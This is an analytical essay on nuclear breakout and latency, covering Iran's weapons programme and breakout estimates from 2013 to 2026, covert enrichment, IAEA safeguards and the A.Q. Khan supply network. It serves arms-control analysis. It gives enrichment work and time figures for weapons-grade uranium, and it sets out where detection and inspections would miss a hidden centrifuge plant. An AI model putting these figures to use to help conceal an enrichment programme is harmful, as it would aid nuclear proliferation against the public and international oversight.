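Iran did much of its known weapon work before it had any weapons-grade uranium. The IAEA concluded in its *Final Assessment on Past and Present Outstanding Issues Regarding Iran's Nuclear Programme* (2015) that Iran had run a coordinated effort relevant to developing a nuclear explosive until the end of 2003, and that some activities continued afterwards. The agency judged that this work never got beyond feasibility and scientific studies and the acquisition of some relevant skills. It found no credible sign that the work continued after 2009 or that Iran had diverted nuclear material to it.

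In early 2018, Israeli agents removed from Iran an archive on its nuclear weapons programme. *The Iran Nuclear Archive* (Arnold, Bunn and colleagues, 2019) reports that it contained some 55,000 pages and another 55,000 files on CDs. The documents covered Project AMAD, Iran's full-scale weapons programme, from 1999 until Iranian authorities ordered a halt in 2003. *Iranian Pathway to a Nuclear Weapon under the Amad Plan* (Foundation for Defense of Democracies and Institute for Science and International Security, 2019) describes a plan to make five weapons and prepare an underground test site by early 2004. *Breaking Up and Reorienting Iran's Nuclear Weapons Program* (Albright, Heinonen and Stricker) adds that the five were to be missile warheads, and that in mid-2003 Iran was deciding how to disperse the programme.

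An IAEA spokesperson responded to the disclosure by restating the 2015 assessment (IAEA 2018). The two accounts are partly compatible, because a plan for five warheads does not show that Iran was close to making one, and Iraq's schedule had been just as confident. But in a later version of their study, Arnold and colleagues concluded that Iran had made more technical progress than outsiders had understood, with help from foreign scientists and access to several foreign weapon designs. They worked from samples that Israel had selected, and Israel had taken only about a fifth of the stored documents, according to the Belfer Center. The details may therefore be unreliable, and Iran's files may have contained more.

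Any later estimate of Iran's time to a weapon depends partly on how much of AMAD's work survived the halt, which enrichment data cannot show. The Congressional Research Service notes that IAEA reports have indicated that Iran has neither a viable weapon design nor a suitable system for detonating the explosives, and that it may lack experience with uranium metal. If so, Iran would have a head start on the non-nuclear parts but a good deal left to do.

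### How long for a device, a test or a missile warhead

Published estimates often refer to "a bomb" without specifying which kind. A crude device only has to explode, perhaps after delivery by truck or aircraft. A tested device has already produced a full nuclear explosion. A missile warhead has to be small and light enough for its missile, and to work after the flight.

| Who estimated, and when | What they estimated | Time | Reported by |
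|---|---|---|---|
| US intelligence, 2015 | Iran: a device ready to test, excluding the material | 1 year | Congressional Research Service |
| Israeli assessment, leaked in June 2020 | Iran: "a bomb" | About 2 years | Arms Control Association |
| US State Department, April 2022 | Iran: the remaining weapon work, excluding the material | About 1 year | Congressional Research Service |
| General Mark Milley, March 2023 | Iran: "an actual nuclear weapon" | Several months | Congressional Research Service |
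| Inspectors, after the 1991 war | Iraq: a first device, from the order of August 1990 | Roughly 10 to 16 months | Albright |
| Iraqi officials, to inspectors in the 1990s | Iraq: a new missile to carry the weapon | 2 years after the planned first weapon | IAEA |

The four estimates for Iran range from several months to two years, and all were made within a period of less than eight years. Iran may have learned something in that time, but the estimators may also have meant different things. The State Department described its figure as Iran's "fastest reasonable path" given what the agencies knew of its gaps. Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, did not explain his assumptions. US estimates generally cover only the time needed to build a device suitable for a test explosion, not the test itself or the work of fitting a warhead to a missile.

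A state can go from a first device to a usable weapon without a nuclear test. The head of Iraq's programme told inspectors that Iraq would not have tested until it had a few weapons, and that it meant to gain confidence through experiments short of a nuclear explosion. Testing matters more for missile warheads, which need smaller, lighter designs. The Arms Control Association observes that states have typically carried out several nuclear tests to perfect them. A state that skips these tests saves time and avoids explosions that foreign monitors would very likely detect, but it has to rely on an unproven warhead.

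### What the clock should count

The main argument for counting only the material is that outsiders can observe it more easily than the rest of a weapons programme. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Can Iran Gain Nuclear Weapons Capability While Complying with the Deal?* calls fissile material the hardest part of a weapon to master and the easiest to observe. Iraq and Iran both support the claim about observation. Inspectors began work in Iraq in 1991, but learned of the crash programme only after Hussein Kamel, who had run Iraq's weapons industry, defected in August 1995. In Iran's case, outsiders were still revising their view of AMAD 15 years after the halt because of what they found in the archive. If negotiators had set a minimum time for weaponization, they would have had no reliable way to check it.

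The Center goes further and argues that other governments assume a state has a nuclear weapons capability once they believe it can produce the material, because it might by then be "a turn of a screwdriver" from a bomb. Iraq's five months of preparation showed that this is badly wrong for an unprepared state. It is more reasonable as a planning assumption, since foreign governments may find out too late that a state was prepared.

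The Arms Control Association objects that people take "breakout" to mean building a bomb. This makes the danger look more immediate than it is and may lead governments to believe they must act before the first significant quantity exists, a belief that can be used to justify a military strike. The issue became pressing when the United States and Israel attacked Iran in 2026. Experts said Iran could have completed the remaining enrichment in only weeks, but Jeffrey Lewis, a nonproliferation specialist, told Scientific American that there was "no evidence that Iran was close to a nuclear weapon". An interview carried by the London defence institute RUSI, *US and Israel said Iran’s nuclear weapons research was a reason for war* (2026), likewise said that Iran would still have had to build a warhead, mount it on a delivery system and, above all, decide to do so.

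The Association is also right that other governments would still have time to intervene after breakout, but those months are less useful than the ones before it. Inspectors know where the declared enrichment plants are, whereas a state can move a few dozen kilograms of uranium to a workshop that nobody has found. The Association accepts that the later steps are easier to hide. A government planning its response would be unwise to count on the whole interval.

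Material is therefore the right thing to limit in an agreement, and US officials described breakout time in roughly those terms, as a "useful metric" for quantifying their negotiating goals. But breakout time is a poor guide to how soon a country could have a bomb, which is what the public wants to know. Officials can address this by also giving the time to a weapon, as the 2020 Israeli assessment did when it put Iran six months from the material and about two years from a weapon.

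## Covert facilities and the limits of a clock based on declared ones

Breakout estimates usually cover only the centrifuges a state has declared. The one-year figure for Iran did the same, so it left out sneakout, or production in undeclared plants. As the Congressional Research Service notes, the figure therefore did not fully measure Iran's potential to produce nuclear weapons.

A government that starts making weapons-grade uranium at declared plants reveals its decision months before it has a weapon to deter an attack, because inspectors visit those plants and foreign air forces know where they are. In the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Iran* (2007), a National Intelligence Estimate, US intelligence agencies judged with moderate confidence that Iran would probably use covert facilities rather than declared ones to make highly enriched uranium for a weapon. Moderate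 confidence meant that the information was credible and plausible but lacked enough corroboration for a firmer judgement. It is unclear whether the agencies still hold this view, and neither they nor the IAEA has publicly described evidence that Iran is secretly producing fissile material.

Acton (2014), in *Who Cares about an Iranian Nuclear Breakout?*, therefore argued that American negotiators had the wrong priority. If Iran would almost certainly build a secret parallel programme, he argued, the United States should press for more transparency and be more willing to compromise on the number of declared centrifuges. Reuters' *Big powers aim to tackle any Iran bomb sneakout risk* (2014) reported that other Western strategists also thought sneakout might be a bigger risk than breakout, and that the powers shaped their demands partly to prevent it.

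### Two clocks

A state that wants a bomb's worth of material has to finish before other governments discover the work and stop it. Measured from the day the work begins, it succeeds if

$$T_{\text{produce}} < T_{\text{detect}} + T_{\text{respond}}$$

Detection is quick and almost certain at a declared plant, but at a hidden one it may take years or never happen. However, the production clock for a hidden plant has to include construction, because the building site can reveal the plant before it enriches any uranium.

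Velland, the invented state, needs two months at its declared plant. If inspectors notice after two weeks and other governments need a month to organize an air strike, the strike comes two weeks before Velland can finish. If Velland instead spends 18 months building a hidden plant with a fifth of the capacity and ten months running it, the attempt takes 28 months but succeeds if nobody finds the plant in the first 27. With a 2 percent chance of discovery each month, Velland has a 58 percent chance of success. At 5 percent a month the chance of success falls to 25 percent, and at 10 percent to 6 percent.

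The slow, hidden plant is therefore a better choice than the fast, declared one even when discovery is fairly likely, provided that other governments are able and willing to strike within six weeks. If they would rely on sanctions that take six months to work, the declared plant is the better choice, because it would finish long before the sanctions had any effect and a hidden plant would only add the risk of discovery. Lengthening breakout time makes an open dash riskier, which makes the hidden route more attractive.

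A very large declared plant can make secrecy unnecessary. Goldston, Walker and Glaser studied a commercial plant with a capacity of 4 million SWU a year. If its operator reconfigured one-eighth of it and used ten days' output of uranium enriched to 5 percent as feed, that part could produce 17 significant quantities a month, or about one every two days. Because inspectors who took two weeks to notice would be far too late, the physicists recommend unattended instruments that could detect the change quickly and prompt the IAEA to follow up.

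### How enriched uranium shrinks the plant

A state that has already enriched uranium openly has less enrichment left to do in secret. Goldston (2026), in *Iran’s Stockpile of Highly Enriched Uranium*, used IAEA data to estimate that one Iranian cascade of 175 IR-6 centrifuges, an advanced model, does 912 separative work units (SWU) a year. Dividing the work needed to produce 28 kg of weapons-grade uranium by that figure gives the time one cascade would take, which depends heavily on how enriched the starting material is.

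| Starting material | Work needed | Time with one cascade | Cascades needed to finish in 25 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium | 5,400 SWU | 5.9 years | About 86 |
| 3.67% | 1,930 SWU | 2.1 years | About 31 |
| 20% | 520 SWU | 7 months | About 8 |
| 60%, with 0.3% tails | 130 SWU | 7 weeks | About 2 |
| 60%, with 20% tails | 63 SWU | 25 days | 1 |

The last row matches Goldston's figure of one weapon's worth every 25 days. Before the Israeli and American strikes of June 2025, Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60 percent, enough for nine weapons by his calculation. Producing that stock had taken about 55,330 SWU, and raising all of it to 90 percent would take another 564, which one cascade could do in seven and a half months. By contrast, early in 2020, before Iran had any 60 percent uranium, the Institute for Science and International Security's *Iranian Breakout Estimates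 and Enriched Uranium Stocks* estimated that breakout at a hypothetical covert plant with 3,000 IR-2m centrifuges would take 3.1 months.

Suppose Velland had uranium enriched to 60 percent and needed only six months to build a small hidden plant and one month to run it. Its chance of success would rise to 89, 74 or 53 percent at the same three rates of discovery. It could also leave the uranium in its declared store until the plant was ready, so inspectors would find nothing missing until the last month.

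This weakens Acton's argument a little. Limits on machines in a declared hall do not stop a state from building others elsewhere, but limits on enriched uranium mean that any hidden plant would have to be larger or take longer. The uranium is also easy to move. In OPB's *Satellites show damage to Iran's nuclear program* (2025), Albright said that containers of Iran's 60 percent uranium could fit in cars and that Iran might have thousands of centrifuges it had never installed at Natanz or Fordow. Goldston considers it credible that Iran has one or more hidden IR-6 cascades, because the IAEA has been unable to monitor centrifuge manufacturing there since February 2021. This gap in monitoring is a reason to take the possibility seriously, but not evidence that such a plant exists.

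### Why centrifuges are hard to find

Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, argues that nearly all states could build the basic centrifuge of the 1960s without foreign help, and that a secret programme is "enormously difficult" to detect. Milan (2025), in *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons*, quotes Kemp's description of a plant able to make one bomb's worth of enriched uranium a year. It would fit in a high-school cafeteria, run on a single diesel generator and cost perhaps as little as $20 million.

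A covert centrifuge plant gives off very little. The gas inside is below atmospheric pressure, so a leaking pipe lets air in rather than uranium out. The motors emit radio waves, however. Habib (2007), in *Estimation of the Electromagnetic Radiation Emitted from a Small Centrifuge Plant*, calculated that a detector could pick up 1,000 unshielded Pakistani P-2 centrifuges from between 0.5 and 3 km away. Even at 3 km, covering all of Iran would take more than 50,000 detectors, and the operator could block the signal with shielding. The method is more useful for checking a building already under suspicion.

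*Initial Analysis of the Detectability of UO2F2 Aerosols* (Kemp, 2008) proposed looking instead for the conversion plant that turns uranium into gas for the centrifuges, because gas that escapes there forms particles that sensors might collect downwind. This would not help against a state that took gas from its declared stock and so needed no secret conversion plant. As of the 2016 review *Environmental Detection of Clandestine Nuclear Weapon Programs* (Kemp, 2016), no robust system for detecting weapon programmes from environmental traces was in use.

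American and IAEA officials have sounded more confident, saying both before and after the 2015 deal took effect that they could detect an Iranian breakout at either declared or clandestine sites, according to the Congressional Research Service. The officials and the sensor studies may both be right, because intelligence services also use informants, intercepted messages and purchase records, which those studies leave out. Outsiders cannot test these methods directly, but past discoveries give some idea of how well they work.

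### How five hidden sites came to light

*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) lists Iraq, Iran, Syria and North Korea as the clear cases of clandestine nuclear work that other governments have uncovered since 1991. Fordow, which Western intelligence made public in 2009 (BBC, *Damaged or destroyed*), is a second Iranian site. The starting dates below are approximate.

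| Site | Begun | Exposed | How |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq's electromagnetic separation plants, which used large magnets to enrich uranium | Early 1980s | 1991 | A defector's account and inspections after Iraq lost the Gulf War |
| Natanz enrichment plant, Iran | About 2000 | 2002 | An exiled opposition group announced it |
| Al-Kibar reactor, Syria | About 2001 | 2007 | Israeli intelligence obtained photographs, and Israel bombed it |
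| Fordow enrichment plant, Iran | 2006 or 2007 | 2009 | Western intelligence found it, and three governments announced it |
| Yongbyon enrichment hall, North Korea | 2009, by North Korea's account | 2010 | North Korea showed it to visiting American scientists |

Routine inspection of declared material exposed none of these sites. But the first four were discovered before any of them had made enough material for a bomb, so detection worked better than the delays suggest. Discovery did not always stop the work. Iran still installed and ran centrifuges at both Natanz and Fordow after they were discovered, so for those plants the response mattered more than the detection.

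North Korea is the worst case on the list. Reports that it was developing centrifuges had circulated since 2002, but by July 2008 no evidence of an enrichment plant had emerged, according to Physics Today's *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation*. Little more than two years later, the visitors saw a finished centrifuge hall, which other governments learned of when North Korea chose to reveal it.

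A list of discovered plants leaves out those nobody has found, so it cannot give a detection rate. Five discoveries suggest that governments have missed fewer than one project if they find nine in ten, but probably about five if they find half. A successful programme does not always reveal itself with a test. South Africa built its bombs and dismantled them before the IAEA saw the programme. Heinonen notes that the Soviet centrifuge programme went undetected for years despite a tremendous intelligence effort.

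The known cases were probably also easier to find than those still undiscovered. A reactor is a conspicuous building, and Iraq's programme lasted about nine years and employed thousands of people, any of whom could have revealed it. A single cascade that ran for a month on diverted 60 percent uranium would resemble none of the five sites, so their detection record is weak evidence of how likely it is to be found.

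### What inspections would catch and miss

The IAEA's first defence is frequent checks on declared material. The 2001 edition of its glossary set target detection times, known as timeliness goals, for states where the agency had not ruled out undeclared activities. The goal was one month for unirradiated material that a state could use directly in a weapon, three months for such material in spent fuel, and one year for low-enriched or natural uranium. Inspectors also look for tricks such as dummy fuel assemblies or material borrowed from another site for the day of the inspection.

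These checks would catch a state that removed a large amount of declared uranium, though perhaps not in time. The goal is to detect the loss of uranium enriched to 60 percent within one month, but a hidden cascade could finish enriching it in 25 days. The goal for reactor-grade uranium is one year, and Velland's hidden plant could finish enriching diverted material in ten months. Inspectors can visit more often than the goals require, and cameras and seals may reveal a diversion sooner. But the checks would not detect a plant that ran on uranium from an undeclared mine, because no declared material would be missing.

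The Additional Protocol, which the IAEA developed after the failure in Iraq, deals with undeclared sites more directly. Inspectors can ask to visit places where the state has declared no nuclear material and take environmental samples. This could expose a hidden plant if a satellite image, an informant or an odd purchase had already led inspectors to it. The protocol helps them much less in choosing where to look. A state can also stop applying it, as Iran did in 2021.

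The 2015 Iran deal included measures to make a hidden plant harder to supply. Inspectors would monitor uranium concentrate from Iran's mines for 25 years and the country's production of rotor tubes and bellows, which are key centrifuge parts, for 20. For ten years, Iran also had to buy listed nuclear and dual-use goods through a channel that the other parties supervised. To supply a hidden plant without using anything that was monitored, Iran would also have needed a secret uranium source, conversion plant and centrifuge workshop.

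Each additional hidden site adds another chance of discovery. If Velland needed four hidden sites instead of one, each with a 2 percent monthly chance of exposure, the project's chance of staying hidden for 27 months would fall from 58 percent to 11 percent. These figures hold if the risks at each site are independent and finding one site is enough to stop the project.

Monitoring mines would detect the diversion of the roughly six tonnes of natural uranium needed for a first bomb, provided the accounts were accurate enough and the uranium came from a known mine. It would not cover uranium that was already enriched. Monitoring workshops would detect parts going missing from declared production, but not centrifuges Iran had made before monitoring began or parts from an undeclared workshop. The procurement channel made any unapproved purchase suspicious, but it could not reveal parts that Iran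 made from materials it already had.

### AI tools for hiding and finding

New technology could speed up either clock. Allison and Herzog model a race between tools that help a state conceal a programme, such as 3D printing and AI systems that substitute for scarce expertise, and tools that help others detect it, such as automated analysis of satellite images. They give concealment a starting score of 20 and detection 50. Concealment grows smoothly towards a ceiling of 120, because companies keep improving the underlying tools for commercial reasons. Detection rises in two small jumps, because governments have tended to upgrade it after crises. They also assume that covert attempts begin at a rate of 0.05 a year worldwide.

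If concealment tools double about every three years, they overtake detection in the seventh year, and the chance of at least one undetected attempt within a decade is 16 percent. If they double every seven months, they overtake detection after about a year, and the chance is 33 percent, or 76 percent if more states make attempts once concealment has a large lead. Bigger and earlier improvements in detection almost eliminate the risk in the slow scenario. In the fast scenario, without the extra attempts, these improvements lower the risk only from 33 to 32 percent, because they delay the point where concealment overtakes detection by about four months.

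These percentages come from scenarios, and Allison and Herzog say their model is not meant to predict the future. Once concealment is clearly ahead of detection, each attempt in the model has about a 90 percent chance of going undetected. If the attempt rate stays constant, the expected number of undetected attempts is therefore about 0.045 for each year in which concealment leads, so the results depend mostly on when concealment is assumed to overtake detection. Allison and Herzog defend the attempt rate partly by counting programmes that governments have discovered, which leaves out any that stayed hidden.

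## Buying a head start: the A.Q. Khan network

From the 1980s until 2003, a state that wanted a hidden enrichment plant could try to buy centrifuges instead of developing its own. The seller was Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who ran an international network of suppliers. Such purchases make latency harder to estimate, because a country can import the parts before it has built anything a satellite could see.

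### From stolen plans to a sales business

In the early 1970s, Khan worked in the Netherlands for a contractor to Urenco, a British, Dutch and German enrichment consortium. He went home with centrifuge plans and the names of companies that supplied the parts. According to Montgomery, in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, Urenco had abandoned the design before Khan stole it, and the plans he took were incomplete and inaccurate.

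The design was also harder to build than Pakistan needed. Its rotor, the spinning part, was several tubes joined by flexible bellows and had to pass through speeds at which it could vibrate violently. Pakistan had been planning a simpler "subcritical" machine, whose single short rotor stays below those speeds. To switch to Khan's design, Pakistan had to redo all its enrichment plans. Montgomery cites Kemp's estimate that the resulting design took six years to complete, compared with an average of two for countries that developed subcritical machines themselves.

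Pakistani industry struggled to make centrifuge parts, so Khan bought them abroad through middlemen, who could also fill orders for other countries. By January 1984, he was offering centrifuge technology to a senior Libyan official. For Libya's later orders, the know-how came from a single source, and middlemen arranged for companies elsewhere to make the equipment. The IAEA traced the supply chain through 13 countries, including Germany, Japan, Malaysia and Turkey.

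### What Libya received

Libya is a well-documented customer because it renounced its weapons programme on 19 December 2003 and let inspectors examine what it had. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008) reconstructs two decades of dealings. Libya declined an offer in 1984 because the technology seemed too demanding. A 1991 deal brought drawings and some parts, but a UN embargo the next year left much of the equipment in storage in Dubai. Libya went back to the network in 1995.

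| What Libya sought | What arrived | What Libya did with it |
|---|---|---|
| L-1 centrifuges, Khan's earlier model | 20 assembled machines and parts for 200 more, in 1997 | Tested one successfully by October 2000; began cascades of 9, 19 and 64 machines but finished none |
| 10,000 L-2 centrifuges, a later model | Two machines in 2000; many parts from December 2002, but no rotating parts | Could not assemble a complete machine from the parts |
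| 20 tonnes of uranium hexafluoride | About 2 tonnes, in 2000 and 2001 | Stored it |
| Weapon design and manufacturing documents | A set in late 2001 or early 2002 | Did no weapon work, by its own account |

If each of the 10,000 L-2 centrifuges Libya ordered had matched the 3 to 5 SWU a year estimated for Iran's IR-2m, together they could have produced a bomb's worth of weapons-grade uranium from natural uranium every six to nine weeks. The 220 L-1s that Libya could have assembled would have needed 25 to 33 years to produce the same amount at the output of Iran's IR-1s.

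Libya was also short of gas to feed its centrifuges. Two tonnes of uranium hexafluoride contain about 1,350 kg of uranium, less than a quarter of what a first bomb requires if the uranium is natural. Libya owned 2,263 tonnes of uranium concentrate but could not convert it into the gas. It bought a conversion plant in portable modules in 1986 but left it in storage until 1998, according to NTI's *Libya Nuclear Overview*. The plant was designed to make uranium compounds other than hexafluoride, and Libya never operated it.

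Libya did get one centrifuge working, and it said it interrupted the cascades in April 2002 to move the equipment for security reasons. Jeffrey Lewis was therefore slightly too harsh when he told the Los Angeles Times (2008) that the Libyans "didn't seem very competent at this" and could not get their centrifuges working. Many of these details rest on Libya's own statements. The IAEA found nothing to contradict them but could not reconstruct the whole programme.

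### Iran and North Korea

Iran began buying earlier than Libya and kept buying for longer. *Importing the Bomb* (Kroenig, 2009) dates Pakistani help for Iran, Libya and North Korea to 1987–2002, starting with Iran. Some of the equipment meant for Libya also seems to have gone to Iran. According to the IAEA, Iranian scientists said they saw and received items from the store in Dubai.

Iran started work on its Natanz plant only in about 2000, 13 years after the first transfers. Its IR-1 centrifuge, which the 2015 deal was still limiting, was a version of Khan's earlier model. According to Montgomery, Iran recognized that the design was poor but could not test a centrifuge based on a new design until 2009. Unlike Libya, Iran kept working on the awkward machine it had bought until it could manufacture and run it in large numbers, and it eventually installed thousands. Montgomery notes that Libya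 may have wanted its programme partly as a bargaining chip, which would help to explain why it tried less hard.

According to Kroenig, North Korea first received centrifuge help in 1997. Montgomery writes that it chose better than Iran and Libya by adopting the more advanced Pakistani P-2 design, and that it was probably making the parts at home by 2009. North Korea's first nuclear test, in 2006, used plutonium, so the centrifuge purchase did not materially speed up its first bomb, but it did provide another source of material for later ones.

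### Skill that documents do not carry

Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes Graham Spinardi and Donald MacKenzie's distinction between explicit and tacit knowledge, which explains much of this delay. Explicit knowledge can be put into words or symbols, so people can copy it and send it to strangers. Tacit knowledge has not been written down and perhaps cannot be. Engineers gain it by practice or by working beside someone who has it.

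A centrifuge drawing may specify the metal and dimensions of a rotor without explaining why the designers chose them. A buyer who cannot get the same metal, or cannot machine it as precisely, then has to find out by experiment which specifications matter. Experiments are slow because the rotor's wall moves at about 300 metres per second, and a badly made rotor can crash. Montgomery reports that Khan said Iran and Libya lacked "the required infrastructure, the trained manpower or technical know-how". As the seller, Khan had reason to blame his customers, but his account is consistent with the three years Libya took to run a centrifuge successfully after receiving assembled machines.

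Countries can gain nuclear skills by working directly with foreign experts. When China supplied Pakistan with enrichment technology in the early 1980s, Chinese technicians stayed until the plant was fully operational, according to Kroenig. France trained Israeli scientists and let Israeli observers attend its nuclear tests. But such help does not guarantee success. A foreign expert worked with Libyan technicians from the early 1980s until 1992 without producing a working centrifuge.

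### The statistical evidence on foreign help

Kroenig tested whether foreign help makes countries more likely to acquire nuclear weapons, using data on 156 countries from 1945 to 2000. He counted help as "sensitive" if it involved designing or building weapons, supplying significant quantities of weapons-grade material, or building enrichment or reprocessing plants. Twelve countries received such help, though North Korea and Libya got theirs only in 1997. He estimated a hazard model, which compares the rates at which countries without nuclear weapons acquire them. The model controlled for wealth, industrial capacity, rivalries, alliances, political regime and trade.

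| Comparison | Increase in the rate of acquiring weapons after sensitive help |
|---|---|
| All 156 countries | 711% (about 8 times the rate) |
| 18 countries with weapons programmes | 338% (about 4 times) |
| Recipients matched with similar non-recipients | More than 1,200% (over 13 times) |

The second comparison is probably the most useful for latency, because it at least partly separates the effect of help from the effect of wanting a bomb. But it cannot rule out that suppliers chose the most determined or capable customers. Matching has the same weakness, since it can only pair countries on measured characteristics.

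The estimates are also very imprecise. Kroenig's standard errors imply a 95 percent range of roughly 2 to 28 times for the first comparison and 1 to 17 times for the second. Only nine countries acquired weapons in the period, and only three (China, Israel and Pakistan) had received sensitive help. The result remains statistically significant if any one of the three is dropped, but not if any two are.

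None of Khan's customers had acquired a weapon by 2000, so Kroenig's positive finding comes from help given by the Soviet, French and Chinese governments. That help was far more substantial than centrifuge parts. France built Israel a reactor and a reprocessing plant, and China gave Pakistan a weapon design and significant quantities of highly enriched uranium. The study is good evidence that such government help can lead to a weapon, but it provides little evidence on the effect of buying from a smuggler.

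Findings on civilian help also differ. Fuhrmann, in *The Nuclear Marketplace and Grand Strategy*, finds that countries receiving civilian nuclear assistance are more likely to start weapons programmes and to acquire weapons. Kroenig found that foreign help with building reactors was negatively associated with acquiring weapons, and the association was statistically significant in some versions of his model. The two studies measure help differently, so their results do not directly contradict each other, but they are a reason not to treat every nuclear import as a step towards a bomb.

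Montgomery argues that Khan's sales slowed proliferation because buyers committed themselves to a difficult design and all used the same parts, so foreign intelligence services learned what to look for. American and British agencies knew by 2000 that Khan was shipping technology to Libya. In 2003, they tracked centrifuge parts from the factory to a ship, the BBC China, which was then intercepted. Knowledge of the equipment later helped saboteurs attack Iran's programme.

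This argument is strongest for Pakistan, which had a simpler design and dropped it, and weaker for the other buyers. Nobody knows how quickly Iran would have developed a centrifuge alone, and Libya had tried for about a decade to make one work, without success, before it bought assembled machines. The evidence supports the more modest conclusion that the purchases saved less time than the buyers hoped and increased their risk of discovery.

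Montgomery also notes that states seeking help are often the ones least able to use it. If so, the buyers would have been slower anyway, and comparing them with countries that developed centrifuges themselves makes buying look less helpful than it was.

### Could the buyers have managed alone?

If nearly all states could build a basic centrifuge, as Kemp argues, Khan's help looks even less important. Kemp says in MIT News' *3 Questions* that his study covered 21 centrifuge programmes and included interviews with technical directors from nearly a dozen countries. He concludes that the technical barrier gradually disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s, as ordinary manufacturing tools became good enough to make centrifuges. More than a dozen countries developed the technology independently, and many of them, including Italy and Sweden, never built a bomb.

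In the passage Milan quotes, Kemp says that only "a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians" are needed to build the cafeteria-sized plant. American officials had worried about this decades earlier. In a declassified report published by the National Security Archive, the Union Carbide Nuclear Company, a contractor to the US Atomic Energy Commission, judged that a small secret centrifuge plant would generally "not be too difficult" to build.

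The presentation *Gas Centrifuges and Nuclear Proliferation* argues that Pakistan, Iraq, Iran and North Korea, the countries that worried governments most, relied on foreign procurement because they could not make centrifuges by themselves. Their purchases don't prove this, since a government may also import parts to save time or because it underestimates its own engineers. Pakistan's abandoned project to build subcritical centrifuges suggests that at least one of these countries had another option.

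Libya fits Kemp's argument less well, and he treats it as an exception. He says a state still has to know how to run a research and development programme, and that political and bureaucratic institutions held back Libya and possibly Iraq. The qualification is sensible, but it makes his rule less useful for forecasting, because an analyst may not learn whether a government can manage such a programme until it has tried.

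### Adding a purchase to a latency estimate

If a competent state can develop a simple centrifuge in about two years, a stolen design can save it at most those two years. Buying finished machines could also save manufacturing time. A less competent state could in principle save more time, but the weaknesses that lead it to buy equipment also make that equipment harder to use.

Estimates of breakout time should therefore treat each kind of purchase differently. Weapons-grade uranium counts in full on arrival, and a significant quantity reduces breakout time to zero. Uranium hexafluoride removes the need for a conversion plant until the supply runs out. Weapon drawings shorten the design work, but the state must still make and test the parts. Centrifuges should count towards capacity only when they run in cascades, with an allowance for machines that might soon do so.

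This method gives no meaningful breakout time for Libya in 2003, whereas counting the 10,000 centrifuges on order gives six to nine weeks. The order was still a warning, because if the rotors had arrived and Libya had learned to run the centrifuges, its capacity could have grown much faster than its own factories would have allowed.

Drawings are the hardest purchase to account for because copying them leaves no visible trace. The IAEA found that much of the network's sensitive information, including material on weapon design, was in electronic form. Investigators found blueprints for at least two types of nuclear weapon on computers belonging to Swiss businessmen associated with Khan, according to Gulf News' *Report on Libya details robust nuclear trade*. Analysts would be prudent to assume that a determined state can get the documents, and to base their estimates on whether its engineers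 can use them.

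## Iran's breakout estimates from 2013 to 2026

Between 2013 and 2025, published estimates of Iran's breakout time rose from 1–3 months to about a year, then fell to about a week. The best-known figures since then measure the time to a weapon rather than breakout time, and come from US intelligence agencies. In May 2026, ynet's *Despite war, Iran could still build nuclear weapon within a year* described the agencies' view, citing three people familiar with it. The table lists the two measures separately.

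| Date | Whose estimate | Breakout time | Time to a weapon | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2013 | Institute for Science and International Security | At least 1 to 1.6 months | None given | Iran uses its IR-1s and its uranium at 3.5 and nearly 20 percent |
| Autumn 2013 | Common estimate, reported by the Arms Control Association | 2 to 3 months | None given | Over 10,000 IR-1s running and about 200 kg of gas at 20 percent |
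| Mid-2014 | Institute for Science and International Security | At least 1.9 to 2.2 months | None given | Iran has diluted or converted the 20 percent gas |
| January 2016 | US government | About 12 months | About 12 months | The IR-2ms stay in storage, and weapon work runs alongside enrichment |
| February 2020 | Institute for Science and International Security | 3.8 months (range 3.1 to 4.6) | None given | Iran reinstalls the IR-2ms |
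| June 2020 | Israeli assessment, leaked | 6 months | About 2 years | Not public |
| June 2025, before the war | Lincy and Milhollin | About a week for five weapons | None given | All production centrifuges run without a break |
| June 2025, before the war | US intelligence, reported by ynet | None given | 3 to 6 months | Not public |
| After the June 2025 war | US intelligence, reported by ynet | None given | 9 months to a year | Not public |
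| May 2026 | US intelligence, reported by ynet | None given | Unchanged | Not public |

### From the interim deal to the American withdrawal

The interim deal of November 2013 added less than a month to the Institute's minimum breakout estimate, but stopped it from falling further. The 2015 deal did much more. Shortly before it took effect in January 2016, Iran had more than 18,000 IR-1 centrifuges and 14 tonnes of uranium enriched to about 3.5 percent, enough for about eleven bombs. Afterwards it had 5,060 working centrifuges and 300 kg of enriched uranium.

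The breakout estimate did not change when the United States withdrew from the nuclear deal in May 2018. Iran kept to the limits for another year, and in January 2019 Dan Coats, the US director of national intelligence, still put breakout time at about 12 months, according to the Arms Control Association. The estimate began to fall in July 2019, when Iran exceeded the stockpile cap and started enriching uranium to 4.5 percent. By February 2020 Iran had about 1,020 kg of low-enriched uranium, five times the cap.

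The Institute's estimate for that month shows how much one uncertain input can matter. Iran's enrichment method, which came from Khan, has four steps: natural uranium to 3.5 percent, then to 20, 60 and 90. A state with enough low-enriched uranium can skip the first step. The Institute calculated that this takes 900 kg of gas at 4.5 percent or 1,250 kg at 3.5 percent. Iran had 1,113 kg of suitable gas, but inspectors had reported the enrichment of most of it only as between 2 and 4.5 percent. If the average was 4.5 percent, Iran could skip the step and needed about three and a half months, including time to set up. If it was 3.5 percent, Iran fell slightly short and needed 4.6 months.

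Early in its breaches, Iran also started using a cascade of IR-2m centrifuges again at its pilot plant. The Institute saw this as support for its view that Iran would reinstall these machines in a breakout, although bringing back one cascade is weak evidence that Iran would reinstall six.

### Uranium at 60 percent

Iran resumed enriching uranium to 20 percent in January 2021 and began enriching to 60 percent in April. By 17 May 2025, it had 408.6 kg of 60 percent uranium and more than 16,000 centrifuges producing enriched uranium. Lincy and Milhollin calculated that these centrifuges could do about 130 separative work units (SWU) a day. Assuming that a weapon needs 20 kg of weapons-grade uranium, they calculated that enriching enough of the 60 percent uranium for one weapon would take 96 SWU. For the 28 kg that contain a significant quantity, the same method gives about 134 SWU, or roughly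 one day of enrichment.

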